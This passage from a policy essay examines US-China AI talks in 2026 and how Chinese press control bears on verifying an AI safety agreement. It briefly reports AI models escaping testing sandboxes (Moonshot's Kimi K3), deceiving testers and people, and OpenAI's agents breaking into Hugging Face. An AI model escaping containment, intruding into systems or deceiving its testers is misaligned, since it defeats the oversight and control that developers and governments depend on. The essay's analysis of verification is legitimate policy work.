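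At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. Neither China nor the United States signed, so the Seoul refusal now looks less like a specifically Chinese reluctance to accept detail than it did at the time. Both countries' armies probably want to avoid committing themselves.

### The world AI cooperation organisation

China has also tried to set up institutions of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan covered safety measures, computing infrastructure, data, shared standards and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai.

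It is unclear whether the organisation exists yet. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September 2026, a foreign reporter described it as recently founded by China, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik's account of Guo Jiakun's reply includes no correction. But at about the same time, a scholar linked to the Chinese government listed the organisation among China's proposals.

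Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. These countries may be the organisation's founding members, though Asia Times doesn't say so. The organisation most likely exists formally but has done little so far. It would give China a forum in which the United States has no veto, but an agreement there wouldn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

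### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi called AI a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They discussed it at more length at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention it. The fact sheet covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry.

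On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", The Straits Times reported. On 19 May, Guo announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. In his statement, as given in People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors or a protocol.

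| Subject | American account, May | Chinese account, May |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Not in the fact sheet; Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking | Agreed by both leaders |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's main aim | Not in Guo's statement |
| AI for human progress and common welfare | Not in the fact sheet | Guo's main aim |

Similar gaps appeared on subjects other than AI. The White House also claimed China agreed that Iran couldn't have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. A claim that appears in only one country's account may describe what that country wanted, or something the other side heard without objecting.

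In July, Reuters reported that US and Chinese officials would hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first under Trump. No account of such a session seems to be public.

### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the closest match between the two sides' texts. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of 25 September. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Beijing did not comment immediately, but it released its own eight-point list the next day. The table compares the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)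 with the list in China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
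| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; the list uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI |

The American and Chinese texts match so closely on the dialogue, the date and the channel that officials must have negotiated the wording. They had done the same on Iran since May. The American text said Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text said Iran should keep its promise not to develop any. The two versions still differed, but China had now put something in writing.

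The agreed text on AI lacks detail. Neither list defines an "incident", specifies who will answer a call, or says how soon one government must warn the other. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a testing sandbox in Britain that August, with no reported disaster. American officials might want a call about such an event, while Chinese officials might reasonably think that a contained test did not concern the United States.

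It is also unclear what counts as a session of the dialogue. Both governments referred to the "next" one, so they apparently count at least one earlier session, perhaps the leaders' own conversation. The Korea Times took the November session to be Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the dialogue consists of talks between two presidents who have many other subjects to discuss, and engineers who know how models deceive their testers have not yet met under it.

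The Chinese government said more about AI outside the list. In Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), an account of the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said Xi told Trump that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Wang also said the leaders agreed to guard together against the abuse of AI. The Korea Times' summary of the American fact sheet includes neither point.

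### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump had proposed the new name at the United Nations on 22 September because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. After the summit, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that China neither confirmed nor denied this.

On 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked about the US use of "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Global Times' English report, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects" the choice, and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops. This implied that they had not yet reached consensus. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 compared the two official texts in *美國使用｢超級智能｣代替｢人工智能｣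 外交部：尊重美方提法* (2026) and noted that Xinhua had kept "artificial intelligence".

The choice of name could affect what the talks cover, although the dispute sounds trivial and China had good reason not to spoil a summit over it. Scientists such as Zeng Yi use "superintelligence" for a future AI far beyond human ability, while Trump uses it for the whole technology. A channel for "SI incidents" could cover a faulty chatbot under Trump's usage, but nothing that has happened so far would count under Zeng's. Using one word for both also makes it harder to discuss the danger that worries Zeng.

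### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. This time the White House had not published a readout by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the American account comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling the agreement very important and unaffected by the two countries' competition. The same day, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

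The table's entries for China come from reports of the Chinese readout in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* and CNA, and from Xinhua's account of Xi's words in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI in military decisions | Humans must always be involved | Not in any written statement |
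| Rules for AI | "Joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI |
| Human control in general | Trump warned that the technology "may be too super" | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |
| Advanced chips | Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy | Not mentioned |
| The name | Trump said Xi likes "super intelligence" | Xinhua's English account says "AI" |
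| Wider relationship | Trump called the trip a success | An action plan for "strategic stability" |

The agreement on military AI would be the most important result of the three summits if it holds. It goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major military actions". Using a drone that picks its own target in a small border clash might violate the first version but not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after three seconds is involved in the decision.

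In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He thinks China's army wants AI because it speeds up decisions. If so, keeping the promise would mean giving up some of that speed, which could explain why Chinese officials haven't put it in writing.

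A less suspicious explanation is that Xi said something general about human control and Bessent, the American treasury secretary, applied it to the armed forces. Both governments published the 2024 nuclear statement within hours, which makes the present silence more noticeable. When VOA published its report on 24 November, the best evidence for a military agreement was still a television interview with Bessent.

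Trump's "guardrails" also seem to contradict his speech in Shenzhen the day before, in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may not see a contradiction, because he objects mainly to rules that an international body imposes, not to a deal between two presidents. He and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If there is a real plan for guardrails, a draft or at least a list of negotiators should appear around then.

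### What readers in China learned

Asia Times reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators told Chinese readers that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They cited the 28 new partnerships as proof. The American account was the opposite. In May, Bessent said the good news was that the US had an undisputed lead.

After the summit, the official reports were friendlier but said little about the dangers of AI. AI is seventh on China's eight-point list. Wang's long account for domestic readers is mostly about ceremony, trade and friendship, and its one paragraph on AI doesn't mention the incident channel. Qiushi's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reprinted the spokesperson's answer about the name, from which Party officials could learn that the Americans had a new word that China had not adopted.

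Li Yan's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026) gave readers a much better idea of why the governments were talking, but she wrote it for HK01, a Hong Kong outlet, rather than a mainland one. It mentioned frontier models that had broken out of sandboxes, found vulnerabilities by themselves and deceived people. Li directs technology and cybersecurity research at CICIR, the think tank run by Fu Xiaoqiang, who wrote the November article on deepfakes in Study Times.

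### What China asks for and why Americans object

China wants countries to agree on AI rules mainly through the United Nations. At the 28 September briefing, a foreign reporter suggested that the new bilateral mechanism looked more like the American approach, which he said was limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties. He asked Guo whether China was changing its position. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington as part of building stable relations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

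The two tracks are compatible up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own missiles while the UN discussed disarmament for all countries. But China gains votes and goodwill at the UN by promising poorer countries access to AI. Li lists a General Assembly resolution on helping them build AI capacity, and a fund for the same purpose. Some of those countries could see a private agreement with Trump to restrict powerful models as the rich keeping the best technology for themselves.

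The sharpest demand is about chips. Li writes that a responsible country can't use core technology as a bargaining chip, or stretch the idea of national security to block the global AI supply chain. Wang made a similar complaint about American trade policy. He also said that "fairness", one of the three principles both presidents had endorsed for the relationship, means not seeking one-sided "absolute advantage".

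The US government wants an advantage. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump had also said in September that he wasn't looking to open the technology up to China and wouldn't slow down.

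American officials have reasons besides rivalry to oppose equal access. The White House has accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and equal access would reward the alleged theft. But a lead in AI protects Americans only from AI built in other countries. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The Chinese argument for equal access has a similar weakness, because buying more chips wouldn't make Chinese laboratories more willing to test for loss of control.

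Misuse by criminals and terrorists is probably the easiest subject to agree on. Bessent wants to keep models away from non-state actors, and Wang says both leaders want to prevent abuse. Li proposes early warnings of risks, notification of safety incidents and red lines for highly dangerous behaviour, all of which would fit the narrower American approach. But a serious rule against letting non-state actors have the strongest models would be a greater burden on China, because Chinese companies publish the weights of theirs and the leading American companies mostly don't.

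Li also asks whether the two countries can find a way to "jointly control the pace of development" (共同控制發展節奏). She observes that AI development has sped up as calls to slow it have grown louder, because nobody wants to stop alone. Her article appeared less than a month after Global Times attacked American executives for proposing a slowdown among democracies. The article doesn't commit the government to anything, but it suggests that at least one well-connected Chinese institution objects less to slowing down than to terms that would leave China behind.

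## How information control affects an international agreement

A hypothetical agreement between the United States and China might bar companies from releasing a frontier model before testing whether it can evade human control. American officials would want to know whether China's leaders intended to keep the agreement, what consequences they would face for breaking it, and whether anyone abroad would notice if they did. China's control of the news makes these questions harder to answer, though in some ways it could make an agreement easier to reach.

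### Reading intentions through a controlled press

Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* appeared in English on 16 September 2026, just over a week before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. It quoted a telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, who thought American companies wanted a slowdown to stop Chinese rivals from catching up. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) described Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it, much like their American counterparts. An American official could have concluded from the Global Times article that nobody in China would consider slowing down.

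State media publish some articles to influence foreigners, so a warning about AI might mean that China's leaders are worried, or only that they want to look responsible before a summit. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps to work out how strongly such a warning suggests that they are worried.

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst in Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about losing control of AI. A Party journal then prints a strong warning. She thinks the journal would do so with probability 0.8 if the leaders were worried and 0.4 if they weren't. Her new estimate is:

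(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.46

In 100 such situations, the leaders would be worried in 30, and the journal would print a warning in 24 of those. The journal would also print a warning in 28 of the other 70, when the leaders were unworried. So the leaders would be worried in 24 of the 52 situations where a warning appeared. The analyst should take the article seriously but still think it slightly more likely that the leaders aren't worried.

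The warning's wording matters less than how much more likely the warning is when leaders are worried than when they aren't. Each calculation in the table starts from the same 30 per cent probability.

| Invented evidence | Probability if leaders are worried | Probability if they aren't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning in a Party journal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% |
| A warning that diplomats wanted in print before a summit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% |
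| No warning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| A binding rule that delays releases of AI models | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% |

Even worried leaders might not issue the binding rule, because they also want growth. But unworried leaders would hardly ever issue it, so it would be the best evidence in the table that leaders are worried. A second newspaper's warning would add little evidence if the Propaganda Department had ordered both warnings.

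Qiushi's November article on risks to human survival probably belongs between the first two rows. Its readers are mostly Party officials, so it is harder to explain as diplomacy than an English-language editorial in Global Times. But it came out three days before the Shenzhen summit.

There is a good argument that outsiders can learn more from a controlled press than from a free one. If an unusual warning appears in the Party's main journal, someone with authority has probably allowed it, whereas an opinion piece in an American newspaper reveals almost nothing about the president's plans. Chinese observers find the United States harder to interpret because so many people speak at once. The experts in Global Times treated the technology executives who wanted a slowdown and the officials who rejected one as part of a single plan to contain China. People used to a centrally directed press may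 find it hard to believe that these Americans simply disagree.

Foreigners can also study what Chinese companies and regulators do. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) thinks Chinese companies expect runaway self-improvement to be a long way off because they lack computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree. He points to their work on supply chains, wider use of AI and rules on political content. Such work is harder to fake than an editorial, but foreigners can learn little from it about what leaders might accept if they became more worried.

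### Making promises believable

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise or failing to carry out a public threat. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why some threats in international crises are believable. If a president makes a public commitment and then backs down, opponents and journalists can attack him and voters can remove him. Foreign governments know this, so they have more reason to believe him.

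A ruler who controls the press and holds no competitive elections would seem to face few such costs. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, found another way for such a ruler to be believed. Protests against foreigners are dangerous for an authoritarian government because the crowd may turn on it, and breaking up a patriotic protest does political damage. When Beijing allows one, it takes a visible risk and makes it harder to back down. When it stops one, foreigners can infer that it wants to settle the dispute.

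In 1999, Beijing allowed large protests after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it prevented street protests. Weiss argues that Beijing's handling of protests in the two crises affected how determined American officials thought it was.

Weiss's mechanism doesn't transfer well to AI safety. People in China don't protest to demand that companies test their models, and most of the independent groups that might organise such protests are gone. Protests also help Beijing show that it won't give in, whereas an AI agreement requires it to show restraint. Public anger over American chip controls would fit the mechanism much better, but it would make a deal harder.

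Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested public reactions more directly in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, which reports two survey experiments on territorial disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty. If people judge promises about AI in a similar way, a leader could promise "joint guardrails" without risking public disapproval, because nobody could say when he had broken the promise. Abandoning a commitment to test every frontier model from next June would be riskier.

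Chinese people would also have to know about the promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television a promise about military decisions, but Xinhua's wording, as quoted by Rediff, referred only generally to human control. Someone who read only that wording wouldn't know about the promise.

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many authoritarian leaders face audience costs from the senior officials who could remove them, much as elected leaders do from voters. This described China reasonably well under Xi's predecessors, but it is less convincing now that Xi has removed the presidential term limit and filled the top of the Party with allies. Few of them seem likely to challenge him over a broken promise on AI testing.

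Control of information can also make an agreement easier to reach. A government that can quiet nationalists can make concessions that would drive an elected one from office. Xi could let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre and keep bloggers from calling it a national humiliation. The same power would make the agreement easier to abandon, because he could later send the inspectors home without much criticism.

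Beijing could therefore make itself more believable by accepting some losses before an agreement. If the CAC delayed a popular model for failing a test for deception, and let foreign specialists see the results, the developer would lose money whatever the public thought. The planned mandatory standard on AI agents could produce similar evidence if regulators enforce it.

### Detecting a breach

Suppose a Chinese company breaks the imaginary agreement by skipping the tests. In an open society, outsiders might learn of it through a journalist, an employee, an academic, a campaign group or a rival company. If each of these five channels independently has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the breach (again an invented number), the probability that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The probability that at least one exposes it is therefore about 67 per cent.

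If censorship and fear close three of the channels, the probability that the other two both miss a company's violation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of detection therefore falls from more than half to 36 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that the channels are independent. A journalist often learns of a breach from an employee, and the campaign group reads about it in the journalist's article. One order from the Propaganda Department can silence all of them, so five newspapers that answer to the same official may detect few more breaches than one would. If such an order makes every channel fail in half of all cases, and each channel has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a breach in the other half, each still detects 20 per cent of breaches on average, but the five together detect only 46 per cent.

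The same arithmetic shows why technical checks are attractive. Adding one inspection with a 50 per cent chance of success to the two surviving channels raises detection to 68 per cent, slightly more than with the original five channels. This works only if the inspection is independent, which it isn't if the company chooses which servers the inspectors see.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
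|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | A large undeclared data centre | What the computers inside are doing |
| Records kept by AI chips | A large training run that nobody declared | Runs on smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips and safeguards are really there | Sites they don't know about |
| Foreign tests of released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Models the company keeps to itself |

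Chip records are the most ambitious of these ideas. A chip could regularly save a snapshot of the model in training, and inspectors could compare the snapshots with the company's own account of how it trained the model. For now, such a system could cover much of China's advanced AI, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American hardware. But McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that they also smuggle chips through other countries and rent them through the cloud. Beijing would also distrust the records, because an American recording device in every chip would closely resemble a back door. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors.

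Open-weight models already give foreigners one way to learn about Chinese AI that Chinese censors don't control. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't need a Chinese newspaper or regulator to discover that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past its sandbox. If Beijing starts keeping China's strongest models within the country, criminals abroad will be less likely to use them, but foreign governments will lose one of their best ways of checking them.

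No technical check covers every promise. A limit on the size of training runs is relatively easy to check, because large runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A promise to test models for deception is harder, since a company could run the test badly on purpose. The military understanding that Bessent described may be impossible to check, because neither army will show the other the software that recommends its targets.

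China's central government could also be deceived. In the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and switched off monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city with a famous AI company would have similar reasons to protect it, and an engineer there might not correct the record because whistleblowers have so little protection. Xi could sincerely promise that Chinese companies would run the tests and be wrong. Better inspection would therefore help the Chinese leadership too, which is one reason it might agree to some.

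### What Soviet arms control suggests

The Soviet Union controlled its press at least as tightly as China does, but it signed several arms agreements that the United States could largely verify. The best of these agreements depended very little on what Soviet citizens could say.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The 1972 US-Soviet missile agreement limited launchers that satellites could count, and both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

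These methods caught at least one important breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the radar was a violation. Finding it didn't require an open Soviet press, but an open press might have shortened the six years of denial.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is the discouraging case. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the Russian government didn't admit it until 1992, after the Soviet collapse. Satellites were of little use because the work could be done in ordinary-looking laboratories. The Soviet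 state also protected the secret by controlling doctors, scientists and newspapers.

AI resembles both cases. Training the largest models requires data centres that are about as hard to hide as a radar station. But once a model exists, a company can copy it, change it or remove its safeguards in an ordinary office. An agreement about large data centres could probably work despite Chinese censorship, much as the missile treaties worked despite Soviet censorship. A ban on dangerous modifications would be more like the biological weapons treaty, and would probably achieve little unless insiders could speak out.

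The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory in each other's country. This does not prove that inspection works without openness, because Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing censorship at the same time and may have accepted inspectors and criticism for the same reason. China is slightly better evidence, since it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites without allowing a free press.

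The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on ways to check each other, without having to help each other build missiles. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data, and suggests that China and the United States could similarly compare ways of testing models for help with biological or chemical weapons.

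Hotlines between governments are a weaker precedent. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, according to a Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline. War on the Rocks dates the first such link between the American and Chinese leaders to 1998, and an agreement on a defence link to 2008. Yet after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel for AI incidents could also go unanswered, or the Chinese official who answers might not yet have heard what happened in a company's laboratory.

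### American secrecy and changes of government

Chinese negotiators have their own reasons for distrust. In June 2026 American officials reportedly told CAISI, the US government's main testing centre for AI models, to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society. An executive order that month set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of thresholds could help attackers, but it means Chinese officials can't use the test to judge whether the Americans are careful.

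American companies also decide for themselves how much to disclose. The leading ones voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but CAISI can't stop a release. Chinese specialists can't download the strongest American models to test them, and for a while in 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, but only after journalists had exposed the agreements.

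Even so, China probably learns more about American failures than the United States learns about Chinese ones. The journalists could expose those agreements, and anyone in Beijing could read OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. This difference makes negotiation harder because the United States needs more formal inspection to make up for what it can't read in the Chinese press, and Beijing could reasonably see a request for one-sided inspection as spying.

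In an international agreement, political swings are a bigger weakness for the United States than secrecy. The US-China channel on AI that opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being staffed by generalist diplomats with no technical institution behind them. The United States had already left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of violating it.

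NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Trump told Xi at the Shenzhen summit that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump has two years left in office, and two of the officials beside him, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, run departments that had helped draft new chip restrictions announced days earlier. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether Trump's assurance or the restrictions reflected actual US policy.

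The next US government could also be stricter on AI than Trump, who opposes any rules that would "stifle" the technology. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That month, VOA reported, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Beijing may see little point in making concessions in return for a promise from a country that could abandon it or go much further within a few years.

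### Whether talks are worthwhile

McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argued before the May summit that Beijing wouldn't negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He thinks its main concern is catching up with the United States, which he estimated was eight months ahead. He recalls that in Geneva the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

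He finds the same attitude in Chinese writing on arms control. Leading military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. He adds that China never had its own Cuban missile crisis to frighten its leaders into compromise. The crisis clearly sped up agreement between Washington and Moscow, which signed important nuclear agreements nine months later, but both had already signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections.

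McGuire also thinks no agreement with China can be verified at present. He proposes "maximum pressure", which means closing the gaps in the export controls, extending the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and waiting until Beijing fears American AI enough to want limits on it. In the meantime, he would allow a dialogue limited strictly to safety.

The historical evidence for this plan is mixed. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its medium-range missiles in 1987, after the United States had put comparable ones in Europe. But in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and went on building its own bomb. It accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. A government that is far behind may decide to catch up before it negotiates.

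The plan also has no clear end point, since supporters of tighter controls couldn't tell Qian how large a lead would be enough. If Americans never feel safe with their lead, the negotiations will never start. Qian writes that many Americans still describe China as catching up, even though its models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year.

Carnegie researcher Singer (2026) argues for more modest talks in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He accepts that the Geneva talks failed but thinks China has since changed. He cites Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic's Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. Singer would start with how to test models, including how to organise red-teaming, but wouldn't share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts testers use to extract sensitive information.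 Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the area.

In Sheehan's version, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the dangers for its own reasons, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He thinks, for example, that Americans should want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

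If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, Sheehan doesn't ask their American visitors to trust them. The visitors can ask how the officials test for it, what went wrong and what they changed. Bluffing through an afternoon of technical questions is much harder than memorising a slogan about human control. Talks are therefore more valuable when the press is controlled, because they produce evidence that newspapers don't. They still can't show whether a company will run the tests next year. The officials also speak only for the state, and Wang warns Americans not to mistake its priorities for everything Chinese people worry about.

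McGuire, Singer and Sheehan would all refuse to trade chips for promises about safety, and McGuire accepts that a narrow dialogue could prepare for later negotiations. They disagree mainly about whether China will take part seriously before it is under more pressure. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further by calling for the two governments to explore slowing AI development together. A joint slowdown would require checks on data centres and chips, and those checks don't exist yet.

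Narrow talks look worthwhile even if McGuire is mostly right, because they require little and would be informative even if they failed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the new dialogue to cover ways of evaluating advanced models before release, which is close to Singer's proposal. The list of Chinese delegates will be an early test. McGuire's account of Geneva will start to look out of date if Beijing sends people who have run such evaluations, along with an official who can order companies to act on them, but his scepticism will be much harder to answer if it sends diplomats to talk about chips again.
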